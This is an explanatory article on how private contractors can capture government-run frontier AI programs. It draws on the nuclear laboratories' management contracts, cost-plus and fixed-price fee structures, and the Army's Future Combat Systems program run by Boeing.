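# Contractor capture of government-run frontier AI programs

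## What contractor capture is and how governments pay private firms for technology

Contractor capture occurs when a public program comes to serve the interests of the firms that the government pays to carry it out, because those firms have gained influence over the program's goals, its terms, the checking of their work, or the results. The phrase has no legal definition. It adapts an older idea from economics, regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. A contractor's position differs from a regulated firm's because the government is also its customer, and sometimes has no other supplier.

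Contractor capture matters for artificial intelligence because very few organizations know how to build the most advanced systems. Those organizations are frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX's xAI division and a few others. Several proposals would have the US government start a national AI project, a program in which the state directs, funds and at least partly controls the development of the most advanced AI. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though the proposals define it differently. No such project exists in the United States as of December 2026, so evidence about how contractors would behave in one comes by analogy, from nuclear weapons laboratories, fighter jets and rockets, and from the smaller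 AI programs already under way.

### Goals, profit and control

Capture takes three forms, and a program can suffer one without the others.

A contractor steers the goals when the program starts to pursue what the firm has to sell. The firm may sincerely believe in its product, but it advises officials who know less than it does, and the resulting requirement fits what it sells. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines this kind of influence among nine AI firms with a stake in recent Pentagon awards. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025.) Between 2022 and 2024, the firms and their employees raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. The firms' spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000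 to $7.7 million in a decade. In October 2024, an executive at the data company Palantir published a long essay calling for a deregulated "defense Reformation", and within months of taking office in 2025, President Trump signed orders to streamline defense buying.

That sequence is only suggestive, since a firm can be right about a rule that it pushes for and profits from. The sums are small compared with what the five biggest defense contractors spend, and Donald Rumsfeld was already complaining about the Pentagon's burdensome buying rules in 2001.

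Excess profit, the second form, is money a firm earns beyond what its work is worth. It is hard to detect because the buyer needs to know independently what the work should cost, and with a new technology the seller may be the only party that knows.

A firm controls publicly funded technology when only the firm can run, change or repair it. With AI, the main concern is who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run it. Control also depends on data rights, the government's contractual rights to use and change what it buys, and on vendor lock-in, where the buyer stays because leaving would be slow or expensive. Dubach's blog essay *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* argues that the cost of switching becomes close to prohibitive once a supplier is inside classified systems. A security clearance takes 243 days on average, and contracts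 tend to grow after the award. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, a battlefield analysis tool, grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. But "prohibitive" looks too strong. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and by September the Pentagon was close to finishing the move, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Rival labs were ready to take over the work, which will not be true of every program.

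### Corruption, and the state that commandeers

Capture, unlike corruption, can be legal. Congress has long restricted crude ways of buying influence. Under *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures*, in the U.S. Code, a defense contractor must warrant that it has hired nobody on commission to win the contract, and the government may cancel the contract if this is false. But the warranty exempts a company's genuine employees, including salaried lobbyists. It also exempts contracts for commercial products and services, which is how an agency would ordinarily buy access to a commercial AI model. Lobbying and campaign donations of the kind that the Bulletin counted are legal too. Prosecutors can therefore do little about most capture, so protection has to come from contract terms, competition and people in government who can judge the work.

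The opposite danger is that the state commandeers its suppliers. Trump's order against Anthropic followed the company's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and some saw it as the government punishing a vendor for setting terms. In November 2026, according to Wakeman (2026) in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, the White House ordered contractors to report requests from Congress and to withhold whatever the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts. The columnist Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calling for the state to seize the AI companies, but this has not become policy.

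The November order is a good reason to think that tighter control over contractors can worsen both dangers at once. A contractor that cannot speak freely to Congress cannot easily tell it about an abuse of power, and Congress also loses a way to find out that the contractor is overcharging.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

Dwight Eisenhower described both dangers in his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before he left the presidency. In the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that manufacturers of civilian goods made weapons when needed. By 1961 the arms industry was permanent. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than the net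 income of all its corporations.

Eisenhower thought the country needed this industry, but he warned that a military-industrial complex could acquire "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" inside government. "Unsought" is the important word for contractor capture because it allows for a program that drifts toward its suppliers without anyone planning it.

Eisenhower's less quoted warning comes a few paragraphs later. Research had grown so costly, and the federal government paid for so much of it, that a contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He feared that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also warned of the reverse, that public policy could itself become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". This second warning seems to fit frontier AI better, because an official buying a frontier model may have to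 ask the lab what it can do, whereas a general buying tanks in 1961 had probably used them.

In the address, Eisenhower called for "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" and for statesmen who would keep these forces in balance, but he named no rule or institution that would do it. He also gave no example of a program that a contractor had captured, so the speech is better evidence of what a well-placed observer feared than of what had happened.

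### Five ways to run a frontier AI program

How exposed a program is depends a good deal on who employs the people who understand it.

A government can build AI with its own staff. The knowledge then stays in public hands, and contractors mostly sell chips, buildings and electricity. Hiring is difficult because the people with the skills already work at private labs, on terms a civil service would struggle to match.

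In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, while a company or university employs the staff and runs the laboratory. The American nuclear weapons laboratories work this way. If the government replaces the operator, the buildings stay, and in practice most of the scientists can stay too. An AI version would keep the model weights on government machines.

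A prime contractor is a single company that is responsible for the whole system and hires the other firms. This gives the government one company to hold accountable, and that company is also the one that knows how the pieces fit together and chooses the suppliers.

When a government partners with several labs, its program depends less on any one of them. Each company contributes models, computing power or staff, and in principle the program can continue if one leaves. In exchange, the companies take part in officials' discussions about what the program should do, and they normally keep their own models.

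Buying commercial models is the quickest option and the easiest to leave. The agency pays for access, much as a business would. It has little say in how the company trains the model, usually does not hold the weights, and depends on the company continuing to offer the product on acceptable terms.

The programs that the United States has in December 2026 are mostly of the last two kinds, and none of those described here is a single national project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its first-year portfolio came to 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*), and 11 companies have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium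 (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). It also offers commercial models to its staff through a portal, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force that coordinates federal efforts (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*), and Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*).

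### Who pays when the estimate is wrong

In any program, the government has to decide who bears unexpected costs. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum regardless of what the work costs the contractor. Under a cost-plus contract, it repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee.

Suppose the government hires a company to develop a new AI system. The two sides estimate the cost at $10 billion and agree on a fixed fee of $700 million, 7 percent of that estimate. The task stays the same, but the work costs $15 billion, all of it allowable, and the government chooses to fund it to the end.

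| Type of contract | Government pays | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $700 million | $15.7 billion | $700 million fee |
| Cost plus 7 percent of actual cost (illegal) | $16.05 billion | $1.05 billion fee |
| Fixed price of $10.7 billion | $10.7 billion | $4.3 billion loss |

The middle row shows why Congress bans percentage-of-cost contracts. The overrun brings the company another $350 million, or seven cents for each extra dollar spent. Under the fixed fee, the company earns nothing extra from the overrun, and its fee falls from 7 percent of the cost to about 4.7 percent.

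An overrun can still benefit the company. It has spent an extra $5 billion of the government's money on its own staff, overheads and experience, while risking little of its own capital. It now understands the system better than any competitor does, which puts it in a strong position to win the contracts to operate, upgrade and replace the system. The fees on those contracts are based on new estimates. If the estimate for the successor is $15 billion and the fee is again 7 percent, the company collects $1.05 billion, the same fee the banned formula would have given it on the first contract. A bidder that foresees this has a reason to offer an optimistic estimate at the start. That reason disappears if the government has another supplier to turn to and takes the overrun into account when it awards later contracts.

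The government can also refuse to pay more than the original estimate. It then gets the work as it stands, and a half-finished system may be worth very little.

Congress also caps the fee. For defense contracts, a fixed fee may not exceed 15 percent of estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, or 10 percent for most other work. For architects and engineers on public works, the fee plus the cost of their services may not exceed 6 percent of the project's estimated cost. The U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* imposes the same ban and the 15 and 10 percent ceilings on civilian agencies. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying, contracting officers may not negotiate a fee above the limits. In the example, the company's fee for research could not exceed $1.5 billion.

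The fee ceiling is weak because agencies calculate it from the cost they estimate at signing. A company with no competitors therefore gains from a high estimate, which permits a larger fee, while a company competing for the award gains from a low one.

A fixed price therefore looks like the obvious answer, and the Trump administration has mostly adopted it. *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, 2026 published in the Federal Register, makes fixed-price contracts the default. Officials who want another type must justify it in writing, and above a threshold ($100 million for the Pentagon) the agency head or a delegate must approve it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government’s Default* (2026) that the order does not ban cost-reimbursement contracts.

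But a fixed price protects the buyer only if the buyer can tell a fair price from an inflated one. If the system in the example had cost $8 billion to develop, a company on a fixed price of $10.7 billion would have made a profit of $2.7 billion, about 34 percent of its costs, and the fee ceilings would not have applied. Crowder (2026), an executive at a company that sells to government contractors, tells them in *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon* that the order lets firms with the right systems earn more profit.

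Fixed prices also suit uncertain work poorly. Nobody can say in advance what it will cost to train a model more capable than any that exists, or whether it will do what the buyer wanted. A careful company would decline a fixed price or pad it heavily, and a careless one might run out of money halfway and ask to renegotiate. A cost-plus contract lets the work begin because the government takes on the risk that no one else will. Congress seems to have accepted a version of this reasoning in December 2024, when it limited fixed-price options in cost-reimbursement development contracts for major systems to a single early production lot, unless a senior official waives the limit.

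Trump's order leaves room for the same judgment. It lists research and the pre-production development of major systems as appropriate uses of cost-reimbursement contracts, which in those cases need a written justification but not the agency head's approval. A national AI project would probably qualify, but its buildings might not, because Congress forbids every form of cost-plus contract in military construction, even during a declared war. If the Pentagon built a data center as a military construction project, it could not use a cost-plus contract for the building, but it could still reimburse the costs of the company training the model inside.

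## The nuclear weapons laboratories and their private operators

Private operators have run the American nuclear weapons laboratories since the Second World War, so the laboratories give the longest record of how the GOCO model works in practice. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California design the warheads. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, does much of the engineering that turns a nuclear device into a usable weapon. The Energy Department owns all three and oversees them through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

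### DuPont's one-dollar fee

The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb, needed far more plutonium than anyone had tried to produce. Engineers had to plan the plants from a reactor that ran at 0.2 kilowatts and chemical studies on half a milligram of plutonium. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and operate the plants. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own account of the project, the physicist Smyth wrote that DuPont accepted only because Groves told the company that it was by far the best qualified and that President Roosevelt considered the work of the utmost importance.

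DuPont insisted on taking no profit and no patent rights. In return, it asked the government for the fullest possible protection against losses, since nobody could predict the hazards. Under the contract, the government repaid DuPont's costs and added a fixed fee of $1, and DuPont had to return any unspent overhead allowance. The contract included the fee "for purely legal reasons", according to a participant's account quoted in the Isegoria blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. DuPont finished ahead of schedule and received 67 cents of the fee.

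DuPont wanted to protect its reputation. Critics had accused it of profiteering during the First World War, and according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, it vowed to leave the bomb business when the Second World War ended. The government later persuaded it to build another atomic site on the same terms as its wartime contract. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* attributed the company's reluctance partly to fear of the "merchant of death" label. A contractor that dislikes the work and wants to leave has little reason to steer a program to serve its own interests.

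DuPont also lacked the knowledge to do so. It understood chemical engineering but had no experience of nuclear physics, so it depended on the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. The Chicago scientists proposed the essential parts of the plutonium process and reviewed DuPont's final designs. DuPont's engineers also used their own judgment. They first accepted a plan to cool the reactors with helium, but chose water after further study. The government therefore had two contractors who each understood enough to catch the other's mistakes, which probably protected it against capture better than the one-dollar fee did.

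### AT&T at Sandia

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 under a contract that informally came to cover the ordnance work at Sandia. After the war, the university's regents wanted to give up Sandia, arguing that an academic institution should not be involved with ordnance in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program, wanted factory management there and chose AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Telephone Laboratories and the manufacturer Western Electric. In May 1949, President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, asking him to take on the job as "an exceptional service in the national interest".

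AT&T agreed, but refused a fee. Furman (1988) explains why in *Contracting in the National Interest*, a history that Sandia published while AT&T still ran it. Four months before Truman's letter, the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. Wilson did not want anyone to think that the company had sought a weapons contract to gain leverage in the case, and he worried, as DuPont had, about appearing to profit from bombs. General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, wanted to pay a fee so that the commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". AT&T still refused, and asked to run Sandia by "good industrial practice" with few detailed cost rules.

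The terms left AT&T with almost no financial risk. The government repaid every expense except those resulting from willful misconduct or bad faith by the controlling corporate officers. It also accepted liability for injuries and damage to third parties, even when the contractor's negligence caused them. Sandia Corporation, the subsidiary AT&T set up to run the laboratory, owned no land or buildings. Its assets were $1,000 of capital, which it put into savings bonds.

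Furman concludes that AT&T had little to gain except the government's goodwill, but her evidence suggests that goodwill may have been valuable. Wilson recorded that the commission's chairman had hinted to him that the Justice Department had no plan to press the antitrust suit. The suit stalled until 1951, the settlement of 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric, and the Defense Department sided with the company in later antitrust fights. None of this shows that running Sandia won AT&T leniency, and the company's importance to defense went well beyond Sandia. But a firm that takes no fee can still gain influence, so the size of the fee is a poor measure of capture.

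### Who owns, employs, directs and pays

The modern version is the management and operating contract, which only the Energy Department uses. Sixteen of the department's 17 national laboratories have one.

As in any GOCO, the government owns the site and the contractor employs the staff. The contractor is often a company that one or more parent organizations set up just to run one laboratory. The parents mostly supply senior managers. When AT&T took over Sandia in 1949, 14 of the 1,742 employees came from the Bell System, and in 1987, 13 of 8,200 did. Because so few staff come from the parents, most of the scientists can stay when the operator changes.

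In principle, the government decides what the laboratory should do and the contractor decides how to do it. This formulation comes from Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), a commission that Congress created to review the laboratories. Congress appropriates money each year, the department assigns it to the contract, and the contractor draws it directly from federal accounts without sending invoices. Unlike the cost-plus contracts of the previous section, these contracts include no estimate at signing for the whole job, so there is no original figure against which to measure an overrun.

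Ordinary mistakes cost the contractor little, because the government reimburses allowable costs. What the operator stands to lose is its fee and eventually its contract, although serious misconduct can also bring civil or criminal penalties. GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes how the department sets the yearly fee:

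1. Before the year begins, officials write a plan with goals for the laboratory. At the weapons sites they also attach a sum of money to each goal.
2. At the end of the year, they rate the contractor's work. Under the federal scale, "excellent" earns 91 to 100 percent of the available award fee and "very good" earns 76 to 90 percent. Some contracts add a fixed fee that does not depend on the rating.
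3. If the contractor has fallen below minimum standards, for instance on safety, officials can cut the fee again.
4. Under some contracts, a good year also earns an extra year of work, called an award term. Several officials and contractors told GAO that this is perhaps the most valuable incentive, because a year of operating a laboratory brings in far more revenue than the fee.

Averaging scores across goals softens the penalty for doing badly on one of them. In 2012 trespassers broke into Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The NNSA marked the operator down for operations that year and the next, but the operator still collected more than half of its award fee both times because of high marks elsewhere.

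When a contract reaches the end of its term, the department decides whether to extend it or invite other bidders. Competition is often limited. GAO found that about half of the department's spending on these contracts in 2015 went to contracts awarded without competition or after only one offer.

### Los Alamos and Livermore change hands

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and Livermore alone until 2007. The Energy Department then handed each laboratory to a for-profit partnership. At Los Alamos, the university's partners were the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms, BWXT and URS. Livermore got a similar arrangement. The department made the change after a run of security and management failures at Los Alamos, hoping that industrial companies would be better at the practical side of running a nuclear site.

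The new Los Alamos contract offered much larger rewards than the university had been offered. It ran for seven years, and the operator could earn up to 13 more years by performing well and finding savings. The department had tried such extensions only in a pilot at Sandia. In 2005 GAO advised it to evaluate that pilot before offering them elsewhere, but the department used them at Los Alamos without doing so. The Los Alamos operator could also earn $63.4 million in fees in 2014, and the Livermore operator about $54 million in 2008.

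GAO's figures for 2006 to 2016 allow a comparison with Sandia, which another for-profit company, Lockheed Martin, ran throughout:

| Laboratory | Available fee as a share of spending | Median share of award fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 3.2% | 81% |
| Livermore | 2.6% | 86% |
| Sandia | 1.1% | 86% |

Sandia's operator was paid a fee rate about a third of the rate at Los Alamos, but it earned a slightly larger share of its available award fee. That makes it hard to argue that the higher fees at Los Alamos bought better management.

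Livermore allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2006 and 2007, the university's last two years there, it earned 92 percent of its award fee. In 2008, the partnership's first full year, inspectors ran a mock attack on the site and found significant weaknesses in its guard force. The partnership earned 54 percent that year, which a further penalty cut to 50 percent because key managers had left before completing a promised two years. From 2009 to 2016 it earned between 79 and 89 percent. The inspection came only about six months after the handover, so the partnership may well have inherited the weaknesses from the university, and the contracts and rating criteria also changed.

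Results were worse at Los Alamos, where the partnership missed its safety requirements every year from 2012 to 2015. It suspended operations at one nuclear facility from June 2013 to September 2016. In February 2014, a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed improperly burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository stopped taking waste for almost three years.

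The Los Alamos operator lost its whole award fee for the year and most of its fixed fee. It kept about $6.3 million of the $63.4 million available, for work it had done for other federal agencies. The repository's operator, which had also had an unrelated truck fire, kept 6.9 percent of its fee. GAO estimated that the recovery would cost taxpayers more than $600 million, and that the lost fees, which made the contractors pay for blunders as McCormack had intended, came to about a tenth of that.

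The threat of replacement was the strongest incentive in the Los Alamos operator's contract. When the operator failed for the fourth time to earn an extra year, the contract's terms stripped it of all the extra years it had already earned. According to the NNSA, the seven further years it could still have won were worth about $17 billion in work and up to $500 million in fees. But the NNSA had already weakened this incentive. ExchangeMonitor's *GAO Raises Questions About Award Term Exceptions for LANL, LLNL Contractors* (March 2014) reported criticism of the agency for granting extra years to the operators of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore although they had not met the requirements.

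In 2018 the NNSA chose Triad National Security from four bidders as the new operator of Los Alamos. Triad is a partnership of Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Its five-year base contract is worth about $11.3 billion. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos Contract Competition* (2019) found that the agency expected a lower fee to save $76 million over ten years, compared with $14.8 million for holding the competition. It also found that the agency's report to Congress left out any expected improvement in safety culture, which officials had told GAO was a key reason for replacing the operator.

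The university belonged to all three operators and the contract terms changed each time, so this is not a clean comparison of for-profit and nonprofit management. The ratings do show that the partnership was weakest in operations and infrastructure, where the industrial partners should have helped most. In 2013, 2015 and 2016 it earned 49, 49 and 74 percent of the available fee in that area, compared with between 92 and 95 percent for science.

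### Whether to pay for performance

Reviewers have since adopted a position similar to AT&T's in 1949. In *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, Mies (2016) testified that award fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the work itself. Mies, a retired admiral, co-chaired a 2014 panel that recommended fixed fees, with contract extensions as the main incentive. Glauthier and colleagues also recommended a fixed fee, set at competitive rates. The six-member panel behind an internal NNSA report in 2022 went further, according to Leone in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 41*. It thought that annual award fees can create a conflict between national security and the operator's profits, and that the parent companies gave the laboratories little help.

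GAO's figures support the reviewers. Across 24 sites between 2006 and 2016, the department paid a median of 94 percent of the available award and incentive fees. Officials can learn little from an incentive that pays out almost in full nearly every year, and it probably has little effect on contractors, except after a disaster.

Judging by those figures, profit also seems to be the smallest danger in this model. Contractors earned about $4.3 billion in fees over those eleven years, on contracts that cost the government almost $193 billion. The fees were roughly 2 percent of the cost, far below the 15 percent ceiling on fixed fees for research. If capture happens here, it is more likely to show up in the size and direction of the program than in the fee.

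### Does the government keep the expertise?

Supporters of the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model claim that it keeps rare knowledge under public control. The record supports this claim for people and property. Sandia's operator changed from the University of California to AT&T, then to Lockheed Martin in 1993 and Honeywell in 2017, but it remained the same laboratory. The NNSA reported that the 2018 change of operator at Los Alamos disrupted no mission work, though it was assessing a competition it had run itself. Under the 1949 Sandia contract, the Atomic Energy Commission could demand every drawing and record the laboratory produced, and it decided who could patent the inventions.

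The people who understand the work are employed by contractors, and the officials who oversee them can know much less about it. GAO found that the Energy Department's 2016 evaluations of its contractors averaged 67 pages, with about one page on cost. Phrases like "within budget" were common, usually without an amount. Evaluators mentioned cost 441 times, but only 48 of those mentions discussed whether the spending was cost-effective. In 2012, GAO had found that the NNSA based much of its budget request to Congress on contractors' proposals that it often did not examine thoroughly, which comes close to letting the contractors set the size of the program.

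GAO put the Energy Department's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities in 1990, and parts of it remained on the list in 2025, according to GAO's *NNSA Contractor Commuting* (2025). The government relies on the operators of the weapons sites for cost estimates, which are not always reliable. In September 2025 auditors checked how the operators estimate the cost of fixed-price construction subcontracts. GAO's *Additional Steps Needed to Improve Cost Estimates for Fixed Price Subcontracts* (2025) reports that no operator's policies met, or substantially met, all 12 steps that GAO considers necessary for a reliable estimate.

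The department disputes part of this. It told GAO that three of its offices review costs through daily oversight, annual planning and decisions about extending contracts, and that the yearly evaluations miss this work. It also said that research is hard to price in advance. GAO replied that support services such as security, purchasing and human resources make up a quarter to a half of the contractors' costs and are much easier to judge.

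The Office of Science, which oversees ten of the department's other laboratories, is a better counterexample. It uses the same kind of contract as the weapons laboratories, but GAO took it off the high-risk list in 2009 in recognition of its progress. So government ignorance does not seem to be inherent in the model. It depends on how well the responsible office oversees the laboratories, and perhaps on secrecy and hazard, which are greater at the weapons sites.

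The review panels found that officials had tried to make up for weak understanding with paperwork. Mies said that over two decades a relationship of mutual trust had decayed into one between customer and contractor that was occasionally adversarial. His panel wanted fewer audits, inspections and demands for data, while GAO wanted more information on cost. These recommendations are compatible, because the panel also told the department to build its own independent staff for analyzing costs. Both wanted officials who can tell whether an estimate is sensible, an ability that compliance checks cannot replace. Glauthier and colleagues counted more than 50 earlier reports with much the same criticisms, none of which had led to comprehensive change.

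### The case for the model

The best argument for the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model is that the alternatives look worse. A laboratory under civil service rules would struggle to recruit weapons scientists, and a private weapons company could take the designs for itself. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* adds that the contractor's staff are largely insulated from political pressure and can speak out as "honest brokers". This matters most when the three weapons laboratories make their annual report to the president on the safety, reliability and performance of the nuclear stockpile. It is useful if the scientists who sign that assessment do not work for the officials who would like good news.

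Sandia is describing itself there, and its independence from politicians did not stop its own operator from trying to influence them. In 2015 Sandia's contractor, then a Lockheed Martin company, paid about $4.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had illegally funded lobbying. The NNSA lowered the contractor's leadership rating but still paid it 98 percent of the total fee available that year.

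Under a lesser-known protection in federal procurement rules, a management and operating contract is supposed to cover work that is wholly or substantially separate from the contractor's other business. Honeywell does not sell nuclear warheads to anyone else, so it gains little commercially from what it learns at Sandia and has few outside customers whose interests could bias its advice.

### What differs for frontier AI

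An AI company running a national project would be doing the same work that it sells to other customers. Its staff would learn things about training models that no contract could make them forget, and the company could use that knowledge in its next commercial product. It would therefore lose nothing by accepting a one-dollar fee, and might gain from the arrangement.

A government-run AI program would also start from a different position than the Manhattan Project did. In 1942 no private firm had a plutonium plant or a design for one. The government paid for the research, owned the plants and kept the patents, and DuPont was an outsider that needed the project's scientists to explain the physics. Today the frontier labs own the model weights and training methods, and private companies own most of the advanced chips. Some frontier labs already work inside the national laboratories, but as partners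 that bring their own technology. To create a truly government-owned, contractor-operated program for frontier AI, the government would first have to buy, license or seize the weights, methods and chips it needed.

The government would also find it harder to keep an AI laboratory's staff if it replaced the operator. Weapons scientists could change employers and stay at the laboratory because their work existed only there and they had no fortune tied up in the parent company. Many researchers at frontier labs hold equity in their employers, so the best of them would have a financial reason to leave with a dismissed operator. Replacement was the only penalty that really hurt the operator at Los Alamos, but at an AI laboratory it would hurt the government as well.

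## Future Combat Systems and the F-35: when the contractor manages the program

Replacing a contractor requires another firm that can do the work, and the American defense industry has had fewer such firms since the 1990s. In the fall of 1993, at a Pentagon dinner that became known as the "Last Supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry warned about two dozen defense executives that military spending would soon fall and stay low. Over roughly two decades, mergers and acquisitions reduced more than 75 firms to five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Together they receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. The end of the Cold War would probably have forced many of these mergers even without the dinner.

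Fewer bidders can raise the price even if no firm's costs change. Suppose three firms could build a vehicle for $8 billion, $9 billion and $12 billion. The first firm has to bid under $9 billion to win. If the first two merge, their only rival cannot bid below $12 billion without losing money, so the merged firm can charge nearly $4 billion more than its costs. The Pentagon also gets two designs to choose from instead of three.

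With one seller left, the market becomes a bilateral monopoly, in which one dominant buyer faces one seller and the price depends on bargaining. The Pentagon has some bargaining power because few others buy fighter jets or tanks. But its main threat is to buy nothing, and the seller may not believe that threat if the military needs the weapon.

### Why the Army hired Boeing to run its program

Future Combat Systems was the largest acquisition program the Army had ever planned. It was meant to replace most of the Army's combat equipment with 18 new systems (crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors) linked by a wireless network. In May 2003 the Army began developing everything at once and planned to finish in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes. All 49 technologies the program depended on were immature by the Pentagon's own standard.

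The Army made Boeing its lead systems integrator, a contractor that manages a program of many connected systems and does work that officials would normally do, such as refining requirements and choosing suppliers. Boeing brought in Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to share the role.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) explains why the Army delegated so much. Infantry, armor, artillery and aviation had always developed their weapons separately, and Army leaders thought an outside company could work across those branches more easily than an Army office. The Army also lacked software and network specialists, although software would control an estimated 95 percent of the system's performance, and it didn't have enough people to run a separate office for each vehicle. By the Pentagon's count, its acquisition workforce shrank by more than half between 1994 and 2005, as Grasso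 (2009) reports in *Defense Acquisition*, a briefing for Congress.

The Army had a plan for keeping control. Its leaders believed contractors neglected development because they made most of their money in production, so they wanted a firm that could profit from development and that they could drop before production began. They also wanted more competition among suppliers, since a prime contractor usually brings its own suppliers. The Army could veto Boeing's choices, and its officials even helped select a fourth-tier subcontractor to build a system to protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades.

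### Boeing as manager and supplier

Boeing also sold products to the program it was managing. The Boeing unit that acted as integrator built the common operating software that every vehicle and drone would have to use. It did so without a competition, and the Army approved. A second Boeing unit won the contract for the soldiers' display software in a competition that Boeing ran. This is an organizational conflict of interest (OCI), in which a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. GAO did not report that either decision was wrong, but losing bidders could not use the government's protest process because the buyer was a private company.

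Boeing's influence over requirements was subtler. The Army set the overall requirements, then refined them with Boeing as both learned what was feasible. The Army originally wanted vehicles of no more than 24 tons, light enough for a C-130 transport plane. Such vehicles turned out to be unable to carry enough armor, partly because a lightweight armor the Army was developing itself had fallen short of expectations. The Army raised the limit to as much as 29 tons, which meant the vehicles needed the larger C-17. The change was probably sensible, but GAO pointed out that adjusting requirements to whatever is technically possible can keep a program going while the Army gets less for its money.

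Boeing also helped test its own work. It and the Army jointly led the test organization, and it recommended how many prototypes to build and what kind. Some Army testers worried that they could not be independent enough while working so closely with the company.

Boeing and SAIC had 28 people for each Army representative on the team developing the network, according to a program official on the contractor's side. The ratio was about 15 to 1 on the vehicle team, where the Army knew more. Both ratios understate the imbalance, because the Army's count included staff from other companies it had hired to help.

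### The agreement, the contract and the fee

The Army and Boeing first worked under an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. The Army chose it to have the freedom to shape an unusual partnership and encourage innovation. Members of Congress objected to using such a loose agreement for a large and risky program, and the secretary of the Army ordered a change. The Army and Boeing completed an ordinary contract in March 2006, covering work from late September 2005 onward.

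The new contract included the standard clauses on cost accounting and the pricing data a contractor must supply. It also barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further subcontracts on the program, whereas the earlier agreement had only required safeguards. Boeing kept the software work it already had.

The conversion still left the government with the risk. The two agreements together were worth $20.8 billion, including a fee of up to $2.7 billion. The maximum fee was about 15 percent of the estimated cost, but the integrators would do only about $8.7 billion of the work themselves and pass the rest to subcontractors. The maximum fee was therefore roughly 30 percent of the value of their own work.

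The payment schedule also favored the integrators. Under the 2006 contract, they could earn more than 80 percent of the fee by the critical design review in 2011, before the Army had seen the prototypes perform. GAO had found that most cost growth in weapons programs comes after that review. The contract also required only best efforts, not a working system. One payment of about $100 million depended partly on updating an analysis of the force's effectiveness, regardless of the results.

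When the Army restructured Future Combat Systems in 2004, the program's costs and schedule grew substantially. The Army attributed the growth to its own changes in scope and then paid the full incentive fee at the next evaluation. That explanation also spared the program a review. If a program's unit cost rises far enough, the defense secretary must reassess it and justify continuing it to Congress, but the Pentagon excluded increases attributed to scope changes from the calculation.

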